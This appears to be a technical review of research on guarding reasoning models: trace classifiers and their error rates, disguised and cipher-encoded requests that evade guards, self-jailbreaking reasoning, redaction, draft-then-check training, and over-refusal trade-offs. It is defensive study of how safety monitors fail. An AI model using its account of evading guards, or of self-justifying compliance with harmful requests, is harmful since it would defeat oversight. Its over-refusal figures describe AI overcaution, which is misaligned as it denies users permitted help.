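Most guard models learned to judge users' requests and models' answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, trained two small guards, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to judge finished reasoning traces. The guard receives the user's request Q and the trace r, and chooses the most probable label L:

L̂ = argmax P(L | Q, r)

The second model needs the request because a list of household chemicals can be harmless after a question about cleaning but harmful after a question about poisoning. It doesn't receive the answer, so it can't distinguish a leak from a trace that led to a harmful answer.

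The guard labels each trace "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful". A "harmful" trace contains instructions that someone could follow, while a "potentially harmful" one hints at a harmful method but lacks the details needed to carry it out. Any other trace is "safe". In a single pass over the whole text, the guard identifies the type of risk and comments on the steps of the trace, then gives the label.

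The developer decides whether "potentially harmful" counts as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the permissive setting). On 300 answers from a public test set, half of them harmful, the larger guard caught 88% of the harmful answers under the strict setting and 72% under the permissive one. But its flags were correct more often under the permissive setting, 96% of the time compared with 83%.

Other guards work while the model is still writing. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses one that labels all the text so far after each token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that such guards label unfinished thoughts and often change the labels, while guards that wait for the full output act too late. Their guard gives a label at the end of each sentence. It detected 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

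When a guard flags harmful reasoning, a developer can record the trace for a person to review, delete the harmful passage from what the user sees, block the answer, or ask the original model for a new draft. Developers can also use the guard's score as a reward in training. *SFCoT* (2026) describes a system that stops generation as soon as one step scores as clearly unsafe. The system in *FreoStream* (2026) lets the model continue while a second checker reviews the flag, and blocks the output only if the checker agrees.

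### Guards trained on answers

Guards trained on answers often miss harm in traces. Li, Wang and colleagues tested six moderation tools on 800 answers and 800 traces from commercial reasoning models, about half of them harmful. For the three models with reported scores, every tool did worse on traces than on answers. On Grok 3's output, WildGuard's F1 score was 67.3 for answers and 53.4 for traces. Traces are longer than answers and change direction more often, and a safe conclusion can lead a guard to miss harm in the steps before it.

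The tools did worst on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces, where none scored above 23. Trace length can't explain this, because the tools caught only 4% to 36% of harmful traces even among those of up to 128 tokens. The researchers found that Claude often treated a harmful request as medical or workplace-safety education while still including information someone could misuse. Experts could reasonably disagree with the guards' labels in some of these cases.

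The table gives F1 scores from the main test, which used 2,200 traces labelled by people. The general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, received either the instructions for an existing answer guard or new instructions written for traces.

| Guard | Traces from open models | Traces from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 56.2 | 33.7 |
| WildGuard | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o, answer instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
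| GPT-4o, trace instructions | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, answer instructions | 80.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, trace instructions | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8 | 81.4 |

Better instructions alone raised GPT-4o's scores by 12 to 15 points, so much of the older guards' poor performance may come from lacking a clear description of what to detect. But the same instructions made Gemma 3 27B perform worse. ReasoningShield-3B scored best on open models' traces, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher than it did on commercial models' traces. ReasoningShield also had an advantage over the older guards because its training used the same definitions of harm as the test. A guard that allows vague hints at a harmful method would lose points on this test for following a different policy.

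*TRACE* tests guards on a different dataset, with 5,000 sets of request, trace and answer from four models, two of which had been edited to suppress refusals. Eighteen guards averaged an F1 of 75.8 on requests, 66.3 on traces and 70.5 on answers. Traces were again the hardest to judge, but the gap between traces and answers was smaller than in many of the earlier comparisons. ReasoningShield was not among the guards. The best score on traces, 84.3, went to YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which Alibaba built to judge requests and answers. Training on traces helps, but a guard can judge them fairly well without it.

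Dividing a trace into pieces also helps older guards. When Li, Wang and colleagues split 200 traces into 100-token windows and counted a trace as unsafe if any window was flagged, WildGuard's F1 rose from 63.9 to 85.3. ReasoningShield-3B scored 92.5 reading each trace whole. Splitting takes more computation and gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard had an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless window, it would flag about 18% of harmless 2,000-token traces.

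Users can also disguise what they ask for. Li, Wang and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful traces in five ways, such as replacing risky words with slang or adopting an academic style. ReasoningShield-3B caught 87.3% of the rewritten traces and LlamaGuard-4 caught 33.3%. All the traces were harmful, so the test didn't measure false alarms. In *TRACE*, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's score on the traces fell to 38.9 when users had written their requests in a simple cipher or a similar encoding.

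### When harmful traces are rare

About half the traces in these tests are harmful, whereas most systems will see far fewer. Even on collections of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, the fifteen models in *Chain of Risk* leaked on about 3% of prompts at most. The share of flags that are right depends on how common harmful traces are:

share right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of traces that are harmful, c is the share of harmful traces that the guard catches, and f is the share of harmless traces that it flags.

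Suppose a system produces 10,000 traces and 1% are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of the harmful traces will flag 90 of the 100. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless traces, it will raise 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, will be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the guard would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of harmless traces.

The next table applies the formula to published error rates, again assuming that 1% of traces are harmful.

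| Guard | Harmful cases caught (%) | Harmless cases flagged (%) | Flags that would be right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| SentGuard | 90.5 | 7.4 | 11 |
| ReasoningShield-3B, strict | 98.9 | 10.4 | 9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B on TRACE | 86.4 | 15.8 | 5 |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the guards. ReasoningShield's 98.9% covers only clearly harmful traces, and it correctly labeled 81.7% of the potentially harmful ones. The tests may also overstate how often guards would raise false alarms in ordinary use, because many of the safe examples in such tests deal with dangerous subjects. Guards should raise fewer false alarms on traces about everyday subjects such as recipes.

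How much a false alarm matters depends on what the developer does with the flag. If a person reviews each flagged trace, the guard in the example reduces the reading from 10,000 traces to 585. If the developer instead blocks the answer after every flag, the guard causes 495 needless refusals while stopping 90 harmful traces, and some of those 90 may have led to safe answers anyway.

A second check, like the one in *FreoStream*, can remove many false alarms. If a second guard had the same error rates as the guard in the example and made its mistakes independently, the two would jointly flag 81 harmful traces and about 25 harmless ones. About 77% of the joint flags would be right, but the pair would miss 19 harmful traces instead of 10. Two guards trained on similar data will probably share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

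### Faulty reasoning needs a different check

The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* looks for nine faults in a model's reasoning, whatever the subject. The faults fall into three groups. The model may misread the problem, for example by leaving out a condition. It may commit a fallacy, miscalculate or contradict itself. Or it may lose control of the process, by repeating itself, drifting from the goal or concluding too early. These faults can arise naturally, but attackers can also cause them. In one attack, worked examples in the prompt steer the model towards a wrong answer. In another, specially made inputs trap it in a loop.

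The monitor is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt. After each step, it receives the problem and all the steps so far, checks the newest step for faults, and stops the target model if it finds one. Gemini 3 Flash, used as the monitor, located the first faulty step in 87.1% of 450 faulty traces. It found 98% of goal deviations but only 42% of missing conditions. It located 94% of loops when its prompt included the list of faults, but only 2% without the list.

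The monitor wrongly flagged two of 193 correct mathematics traces (1.04%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be nearly 4%, and the result may not hold in subjects less orderly than mathematics.

The monitor, using GPT-4o, reduced the success rate of the attack with worked examples against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 78% to zero. An attack succeeds if the target gives a wrong answer. A halted model gives no answer, so the attack fails, but the user still doesn't get the right answer. The paper claims in its abstract that the monitor resists attackers who adapt to it, but says in its discussion that this needs more investigation.

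Checks for bad logic and checks for harmful content need different rules about uncertainty. The monitor has instructions not to flag guesses and hypotheses, because a model solving a hard problem has to try out ideas. But self-jailbreaks often begin with a guess, such as that the user may be a security professional, so a content guard has to check what the guess allows the model to do next.

The letting agency's assistant might pass a content guard, since a remark about late payers in Eastfield contains no slurs or dangerous content. The monitor might flag the remark as an unsound generalisation, but perhaps not if the application file included figures on late rent by area.

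*TraceGuard* (2026) describes another monitor of this kind, which checks whether the preceding evidence supports each claim. According to the paper, the monitor can't verify computation that the trace omits or misrepresents. Content guards have the same limit because they read the same text.

### Finding the harmful sentences

A guard has to find the harmful sentences in a trace to remove them without discarding the whole trace. *HarmThoughts* tests this on 1,018 traces from four open models. The traces come from ReasoningShield's training data, and all were labelled harmful or partly harmful. *HarmThoughts* sorts their 56,931 sentences into sixteen behaviours, which the table groups by role.

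| Role | Behaviours | Share of sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Overriding a refusal; recasting the request as permissible; adding an empty warning | 2.9 |
| Enabling compliance | Assuming a benign user; adopting a persona | 2.1 |
| Carrying out harm | Dividing up the task; supplying knowledge; checking accuracy; getting round obstacles | 60.5 |
| Concealing harm | Explaining how to avoid detection | 3.5 |
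| Preserving safety | Noting a risk; offering a safer alternative; citing a rule | 8.5 |
| Neutral | Considering the user's intent; weighing ethics; filler | 22.6 |

Eight people labelled 691 sentences and agreed well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full collection, using some of the human-labelled sentences as examples. To check its labels, the researchers compared how often each label appeared in the human and machine sets and found similar proportions. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since two labellers could use each label as often as each other and still disagree about individual sentences.

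Excuses make up a small part of these traces. In 70% of the traces that reached the stage of carrying out harm, the five sentences before that stage contained neither an excuse nor a sign of caution. An excuse could have come earlier, so this doesn't contradict the high rates of self-jailbreaking that Mao and colleagues found. But a filter that looks only for excuses would leave most of the harmful text in place.

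Current detectors separate harmful sentences from the rest much better than they identify the specific behaviour. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of the four models. These scored above 0.85 at telling harmful sentences from the others, but between 0.46 and 0.50 at distinguishing all sixteen behaviours. The score is F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the categories so that a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.56 on the sixteen behaviours with examples in its prompt, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.64 after training on the collection. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with similar examples, returned no usable label for 34% of sentences. The researchers say that such failures often happened because a model refused to process harmful text.

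Some errors are unavoidable because the detectors classified each sentence alone, while the labels were based on the whole trace. For example, "This activity is illegal" acknowledges a real risk if the model then refuses, but is an empty warning if the model goes on to help. A guard that runs while the model is writing has a similar problem, because it doesn't have the sentences that come next.

Every trace in *HarmThoughts* is at least partly harmful, so the dataset can't show how well a detector separates harmful traces from safe ones. *TRACE* includes both, and also tests whether a guard's explanation matches the passage that made a trace unsafe. The best guard scored 14.9 out of 100 for word overlap with that passage. By contrast, human reviewers found that ReasoningShield-3B's analysis identified the relevant evidence in 89.2% of 120 risky traces. Much of the difference may come from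 the measures, since a guard that describes the right passage in its own words would satisfy a reviewer but score low on overlap. Such a description would not be enough for automatic deletion, which needs the exact passage.

### What redaction and summaries change

Redaction can make harmful reasoning look more careful than it was. If a perfect detector deleted every harmful sentence from the traces in *HarmThoughts*, about 31% of the sentences would remain. Warnings, safer alternatives and references to rules would rise from 8.5% to 27% of the text. The model would appear to have considered the risks, even if its answer did not reflect them.

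A summary avoids some of this patchwork because a second model rewrites the trace instead of cutting pieces out. OpenAI's advice for gpt-oss and Anthropic's current settings for Claude both provide for summaries. However, Li, Wang and colleagues wrote that almost all providers let users see full reasoning traces, and named Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 as examples.

Both methods can usefully reduce how much harmful reasoning users see. If 100 of 10,000 traces are leaks and a filter removes the harmful part of 90, users will see harmful reasoning in only 10. But neither method changes the answers, so a self-jailbreak does the same damage whether the model's justification for complying is visible, summarised or deleted.

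Summaries also make outside checks harder. A tenants' group testing the letting agency's assistant might read that the model "considered the applicant's circumstances" and learn nothing about Eastfield. A guard that read only the summary would have the same problem. The agency can avoid this for its own guard by running it on the raw trace, using the label to decide whether to release the answer, and writing the summary afterwards.

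## Does checking a draft before release make the answer safer?

Training a small model to draft an answer and check the draft before replying greatly reduces its harmful answers, but usually lowers its scores on tests of ordinary ability by two or three points. The hidden draft can contain the harmful material, so the answer may become safer while the trace does not. In one study, rewarding safe drafts during training largely removed this problem. Developers can also insert a safety reminder into the trace, which takes little computation, but the model still answers many harmful requests. Another option is to choose among several finished outputs, which takes much more computation and reduces accuracy somewhat.

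### How Answer-Then-Check works

Instead of using a separate guard model, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained a single model to answer requests and check its own drafts. Given a request q, the model writes three texts in order:

d ~ p(d | q), then c ~ p(c | q, d), then y ~ p(y | q, d, c)

In a method called Answer-Then-Check, the model first writes a draft d, which summarises in one to five sentences the answer it would give. It then writes a check c, which compares the draft with a safety policy. Finally, it writes the output y, which is either a full answer or a refusal. The user sees only y. The method's training set is called ReSA.

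In one published example, a user asks how to "kill the lights" in a room. The model drafts a plan that covers wall switches, dimmers and smart-home apps, checks it against the rules on violent crime, finds no violations, and answers. A model trained with a rival method, STAIR-DPO, refuses the same request because it might involve damaging the light fittings.

When a draft fails the check, the model normally refuses, whereas solver-guided repair of moral explanations produces a new draft. Requests about self-harm are an exception because a blunt refusal could make matters worse, so the model learns from 524 training examples to give a supportive reply. Two judge models rated these replies better than flat refusals in 88% to 95% of comparisons on 153 test cases.

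### Why a draft can expose a disguised request

Someone can disguise a harmful request with innocent wording, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful information. The danger should therefore be easier to recognise in the answer than in the request.

A test of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, suggests that a guard can miss unsafe answers even when it receives them in full. Cao and colleagues used the guard both as a defence, where it received the disguised request with the answer, and as an evaluator, where it received the plain request with the answer. On one fixed set of 313 disguised requests, the evaluator labelled 203 of the original Llama model's answers unsafe. Using the guard as a defence reduced that number only to 168. The guard had the full answer in both roles, so the disguised wording probably caused it to miss unsafe answers.

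The check in Answer-Then-Check also has the disguised request in its input, but it may do better because the draft restates the plan in plain words. To prepare the training drafts, the researchers gave a model only the answers to summarize, so it had no disguise to copy.

The best test of the draft's contribution is a comparison with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Cao and colleagues built their own version, using the same training requests but having the model check the request instead of a draft. Across two sets of 313 disguised requests, this version gave 62 unsafe answers and the version with drafts gave 42. Drafting therefore prevented about a third of the remaining failures without increasing over-refusal. This gain is useful but much smaller than the difference between either version and a model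 without such training.

### The training examples

Most models refuse to draft harmful answers, so Cao and colleagues had a model without safety training answer the harmful requests. An ordinary model answered the harmless ones and condensed all the answers into drafts. Another model wrote the checks, citing the relevant part of the policy. The researchers kept a harmful request only if Llama Guard labelled its answer unsafe, and a harmless request only if it labelled the answer safe. They also removed checks that contradicted themselves.

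This left 80,426 examples, 35,175 harmful and 45,251 harmless. The harmless ones included 29,072 requests written in the style of an attack, which should discourage the model from refusing because of style alone.

Cao and colleagues report that training on 500 examples worked about as well as training on the full set. They went through the small set 15 times instead of twice, but the model still processed only 7,500 examples, counting repeats, compared with about 161,000. The comparison used one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and four of the eight test conditions, leaving out all four attacks that adapt to the model under test. Five hundred examples may therefore be enough to teach the routine, but not enough to make a model resist a persistent attacker.

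Variety in the training examples also mattered. A model trained with drafts and checks on 63,000 examples, all from WildJailbreak, had an average safety of 75.5%, compared with 64.9% for a model trained on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples in their ordinary question-and-answer form. Adding examples from three other attack methods raised the first model's average to 89.5%. Some of that increase comes from testing on the same methods used in training, but safety also improved against two methods that were absent from training.

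### Results on harmful and harmless requests

The main test used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, each in plain form and in seven disguised versions. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard judged safe, averaged over all eight versions. It also gives the share of harmless requests answered, averaged over the over-refusal tests (XSTest, OKTest and WJ-Eval). MMLU tests general knowledge, MATH500 mathematics and HumanEval programming.

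| Model | Safe answers (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 50.1 | 93.3 | 69.1 | 50.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama, trained on ReSA | 90.5 | 95.0 | 66.3 | 49.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 99.3 | 96.8 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 31.3 | 92.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| Qwen, trained on ReSA | 89.5 | 94.5 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
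| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 98.4 | 96.0 | 72.3 | 75.4 | 80.5 |

Training on ReSA made both models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Many safety methods improve one but worsen the other. STAIR-DPO, for example, raised the Llama model's share of safe answers to 82.0%, but the model answered only 77.0% of the harmless requests. Average accuracy on the last three tests fell slightly after ReSA training, by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen, although Cao and colleagues say that their models keep their general reasoning ability. With reinforcement learning, Llama's average fell by 4.3 points.

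Llama Guard had also helped to select the training examples, so its scores might favour the new models. Two other evaluators also showed large improvements. The HarmBench classifier rated 65.3% of the Llama model's answers safe before training and 95.8% after it. The evaluators' scores differed more on the hardest attack, which adapts to the model it targets. Llama Guard rated 69.7% of the trained Llama model's answers to that attack safe, while the HarmBench classifier rated 90.1% safe. The method also gave the best average safety on two further collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

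### Was prompting enough?

Cao and colleagues compared their method with thirteen defences, including trained models, separate guards and larger commercial models with and without safety prompts. The next table gives a selection. To limit costs, these tests used only two sets of disguised requests and two over-refusal sets, XSTest and OKTest. The commercial models date from 2025.

| Defence | Safe answers (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
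|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to put safety first | 78.8 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.3 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted to put safety first | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted to check the request | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| o4-mini, prompted to check the request | 80.2 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.5 | 82.0 |
| GuardReasoner, a separate guard | 56.7 | 88.6 |
| Deliberative alignment, the researchers' version | 90.0 | 92.4 |
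| ReSA | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| ReSA with reinforcement learning | 99.2 | 97.3 |

Prompts helped a great deal, but about a fifth of the prompted models' answers were still unsafe. DeepSeek-V3 also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers conclude that a model needs safety training because it doesn't know the policies well enough to check reliably. That may be right, but these prompts asked the models to judge the request rather than a draft of their answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a large model would do if prompted to follow all three steps.

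*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also found a prompt useful but insufficient. It tested three models on requests whose harmful purpose they had to infer from a long text. An instruction to consider safety substantially improved all three, but it did not reliably solve the problem, and its effect on legitimate requests varied between models.

### Safe answers with harmful drafts

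Answer-Then-Check deliberately allows harmful text in the draft. A harmful draft followed by a refusal is a leak by the definitions used here, so the training examples teach the model to produce leaks.

Cao and colleagues scored the drafts and final answers with StrongREJECT's own evaluator, which rates text from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest. On plain harmful requests, the drafts averaged 0.62 and the final answers 0.98. The original models, which wrote no drafts, had scored 0.99 (Llama) and 0.91 (Qwen) on the same requests. For requests that the Llama model already refused, training therefore added harmful text to the trace and barely changed the answer's safety. Drafts scored higher on disguised requests, between 0.78 and 0.93, perhaps because the disguise also made the model's plan less direct.

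Cao and colleagues recommend using a filter to delete the draft before the user sees the output, but the draft may still reach logs and other programs.

The check sometimes passes a harmful draft. With the Llama model, this never happened on plain requests, but it happened on 8.0% of requests in the hardest of three disguised sets and on 1.3% and 0.3% in the other two. The total was 30 cases in 1,252 trials. The model gave 46 unsafe answers in the same trials, so at least 16 did not come from a harmful draft that the check had passed. Some may have followed a draft that looked harmless but left out what made the full answer dangerous. Others may be the evaluator's errors, since the researchers found that it had labelled some clear refusals unsafe.

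This gap matters because the model checks a summary and then writes a longer answer. To catch these cases, a developer could have a guard read the final answer too.

### Rewarding the draft as well

In the reinforcement-learning version, the model generates several outputs for each request and training favours those with higher rewards. For a harmful request, the reward is

r = 0.45 S(d) + 0.45 S(y) + 0.1 F

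Here S is 1 if Llama Guard classifies the text as safe and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the output has the three required parts. A refusal earns 1 after a safe draft and 0.55 after a harmful one. For harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the two safety terms count for 0.225 each, and the model earns 0.45 for not refusing. This should keep it from earning a high reward by refusing everything.

The average safety score of the drafts rose from 0.79 to 0.995. The answers also became safer (see the first table), so the change went beyond the wording of the trace. Two evaluators that were not used in the reward also rated the answers safer. For example, the share of the Llama model's answers that the HarmBench classifier labeled unsafe fell from 4.2% to 0.4%.

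But the result also complicates the original argument for drafting, which was that danger is easier to recognise once the model has written out a harmful plan. The model became safer even though it stopped writing such plans and so should have lost that advantage. It may have learned to recognise disguised requests before it drafts anything, in which case the draft is closer to an early refusal than to a trial answer. The training prompt also told the model that its draft should be safe, so without a comparison that rewarded only the answer, it is hard to know how much the reward for safe drafts contributed.

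Suppose the letting agency used the method with a policy against judging applicants by neighbourhood. The first version might draft a rejection letter that cites Eastfield, detect the breach and withhold the letter. Rewarding clean drafts might only teach the assistant to leave Eastfield out of the letter, because a rejection without it looks harmless to a guard. Answers to StrongREJECT's requests are easier to score because harmful ones usually contain harmful text.

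### Inserting a sentence into the trace

Developers can also change a trace while the model is writing it. The earlier experiments with quizzes and lists left open whether this would make a model refuse dangerous requests. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests this directly. A program watches the trace for a chosen marker, such as its opening or a word like "wait", and adds a sentence there. The model then continues from the altered text:

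r′ = [r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, v]

where v is the inserted sentence. In the main safety tests, v came at the start of the trace and read "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant."

XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) originally refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Adding the sentence raised refusals by about 40 percentage points. The two larger models answered less than 2% fewer of the harmless requests, and the smallest model had a larger drop. When the researchers combined the sentence with a prompt that put safety first, the largest model refused about 75% of harmful requests and answered about 95% of harmless ones.

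On SORRY-Bench, a more detailed collection of harmful requests, the largest model refused about 87% with both the sentence and a standard safety prompt, nearly 20 points more than with the prompt alone.

The researchers used different sentences for ordinary tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, a first-person reminder of the instructions raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 points. SEP tests whether a model ignores irrelevant instructions hidden in its data. A reminder raised the largest distilled model's success from 34.8% to 50.2%, while its score on the main task barely changed (81.8% to 82.0%). Text in a trace can therefore improve performance on ordinary tasks, but these tests didn't measure how the safety sentence affects accuracy in mathematics or programming.

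Insertions worked best at the start of the trace. Those in the middle or at the end had less effect on XSTest, perhaps because the line of reasoning was already set. This fits the finding by Wan and colleagues that models with strong beliefs are harder to influence. More detailed safety instructions made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Having a second model revise the trace sometimes worked better than inserting a fixed sentence, but took more computation.

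Two papers from 2026 test giving the reminder at other moments. In one, *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) insert safety phrases where a model seems about to settle on a decision, which they detect from the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions. Across five reasoning models and six test collections, they report safety gains of up to 45.5 percentage points without a loss of core reasoning ability, though the largest gain is a poor guide to the typical one.

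*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) adds text after the trace ends and before the answer begins. One version repeats the user's request, in case a long trace has drawn the model's attention away from it. Another adds a fixed instruction to check that the answer is safe and to refuse harmful requests. The fixed instruction gave the best average safety score on AdvBench. But AdvBench rewards refusal, so the result doesn't show which addition would work better on a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

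These methods work only if the developer can write into the trace, and most providers of closed models don't allow it. They have a good reason, since someone could use the same access to insert a sentence that makes a model less safe.

### Choosing among several answers

Another approach is to have the model produce several complete outputs and release one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applies this to models trained by deliberative alignment. In its version of the training, a strong reasoning model (the teacher) receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes a trace and a response. A guard filters the results. A weaker model (the student) is then trained on the request, trace and response, with the policy removed, so that it learns to reason from the policy without having it in the prompt. A further stage of reinforcement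 learning may follow.

Six student models were each trained with each of seven teachers. Larger teachers gave safer responses themselves but did not always produce safer students. Small teachers could also seriously damage a student's ordinary ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on ordinary tasks after training on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The trained students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, the students responded safely more than half the time to many requests that had drawn an unsafe response on a single try. The unsafe traces still showed signs of safety reasoning, so the students had learned the style of that reasoning but did not always reach the right decision.

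To choose the safest of the eight, the method compares the student with its base model, the version before deliberative alignment. Both models process the request and a response r, and the method records their activations, h, at the last token. It then selects

r* = argminᵣ cos(h_student, h_base)

Cosine similarity measures how closely the two sets of activations point in the same direction. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, which suggests that they were remnants of the base model's behaviour. The method therefore releases the response with the lowest similarity. It doesn't need a guard to read the text, and it doesn't favour a response just because the trace contains an elegant justification.

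The table shows the average change compared with taking a single response. The figures are relative, so a 30% reduction would lower a 20% rate to 14%. DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT test safety, and GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU measure ordinary ability.

| Method of choosing | Harmful responses, DAN | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Score, GSM8K | Score, MMLU |
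|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the base model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
| Least similar, after reinforcement learning | −21.9% | −35.3% | −48.0% | −5.3% | −9.7% |
| Highest self-certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |

Choosing responses by self-certainty, a measure of how confident a model is in its response, made the students much less safe. They were apparently most confident when they returned to their old behaviour, whereas in mathematics confident answers are more often correct.

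Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of ordinary ability as minimal, but a drop of 11.4% on MMLU seems larger than that. The method favours whatever differs most from the base model, whose answer to an exam question may have been right. A developer could reserve the method for sensitive requests, but would then need to identify them, which is hard when they are disguised.

Choosing among eight responses also made little difference against an attack that adapts to the model's replies. Deliberative alignment alone reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% on one student model and from 88% to 68% on another. Adding the selection step left the first rate at 18% and lowered the second only to 66%.

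### What checking costs

Every method here adds work before the user receives an answer, but the amounts differ greatly.

| Method | Extra work for each request | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Intervention | One sentence in the trace | Negligible |
| Answer-Then-Check | A short draft and a check | 35–66% more tokens and 14–33% more time on MATH500 |
| Adaptive Answer-Then-Check | A draft and a check for some requests only | From 15% fewer to 9% more tokens on MATH500 |
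| Choosing among eight responses | Seven more full outputs, and a comparison with the base model for all eight | About eight times the generated text |

A developer can generate eight responses at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait eight times as long, but the developer still pays for all the computation. A separate guard adds delay because the first model must usually finish its answer before the guard can check it. Answer-Then-Check drafts only a summary before deciding whether to answer.

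Answer-Then-Check saved time on harmful requests. The original Qwen model took 177 seconds to process the StrongREJECT test and the trained model took 46, mainly because refusals are short and the original model often wrote very long harmful answers. A service that receives few harmful requests would save little time this way.

The adaptive version is meant to avoid slowing down ordinary requests. Cao and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary requests with direct answers to the training set so that the model would learn to skip the draft and the check when a request seemed normal. This brought running times on MATH500 close to those of the original models. But the model now has to decide from the request alone whether a check is necessary, so a well-disguised harmful request can go unchecked. On the hardest of the fixed sets of disguised requests, the Llama model's share of safe answers fell from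 89.8% to 85.6%.

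## Does training on corrected reasoning reduce harm, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Training on corrected reasoning can remove most of a model's harmful answers. In the most favourable published comparison, it cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 39.81% to 6.13% and lowered reasoning accuracy by less than one point. Training on other safety datasets has lowered accuracy by about 1 point in some models and by as many as 39 in others. Corrections seem to lower accuracy less when they are close to what the model would have written itself, but no study has separated the effect of style from that of other differences between datasets. Needless refusals may be a bigger problem than the lost accuracy, but most of these studies don't report them.

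### The cost as first measured

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss of accuracy in the title of their paper, *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, an ordinary Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. The first set, DirectRefusal, pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed trace and a plain refusal. The second came from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of long traces with safe outcomes. They then asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), general mathematics (MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

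| Model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Training on SafeChain roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.09 points. Training on the bare refusals eliminated nearly all harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.91 points, more than the model had gained by learning to reason. AIME has only 30 questions, so the fall there from 40% to 13.33% is a difference of eight questions. But accuracy also fell from 91.6% to 48.8% on MATH500, which has 500 questions.

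The trade-off between safety and accuracy varied by model. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA accuracy of a DeepSeek model of the same size by only 1.01 points, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8.08 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain's traces were generated by a model closely related to the DeepSeek one. They guessed that a model loses less accuracy when the training data resemble its own output.

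In all these experiments, the safety examples came in a separate stage after the reasoning training. The order may matter, because accuracy did not fall in *Self-Jailbreaking*, where the researchers mixed the safety examples into the reasoning data from the start.

### Where the traces come from

Jiang and colleagues wanted to train on traces as well as answers because the two often differed in safety. On StrongREJECT, 22.4% of the outputs from DeepSeek's R1 models had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, and 1.7% had the reverse. The first figure is far above the leak rates that Li and colleagues found, though the two studies used different models, requests and standards of harm.

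According to Mao and colleagues, the researchers who built SafeChain took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak and had a 70-billion-parameter R1 model respond to each one five times. They kept a request only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random, which left about 40,000 examples. This process filters traces that the model wrote unaided and corrects none of them. It also keeps only requests that the model already handled safely every time, which may be why training on them sometimes achieves so little.

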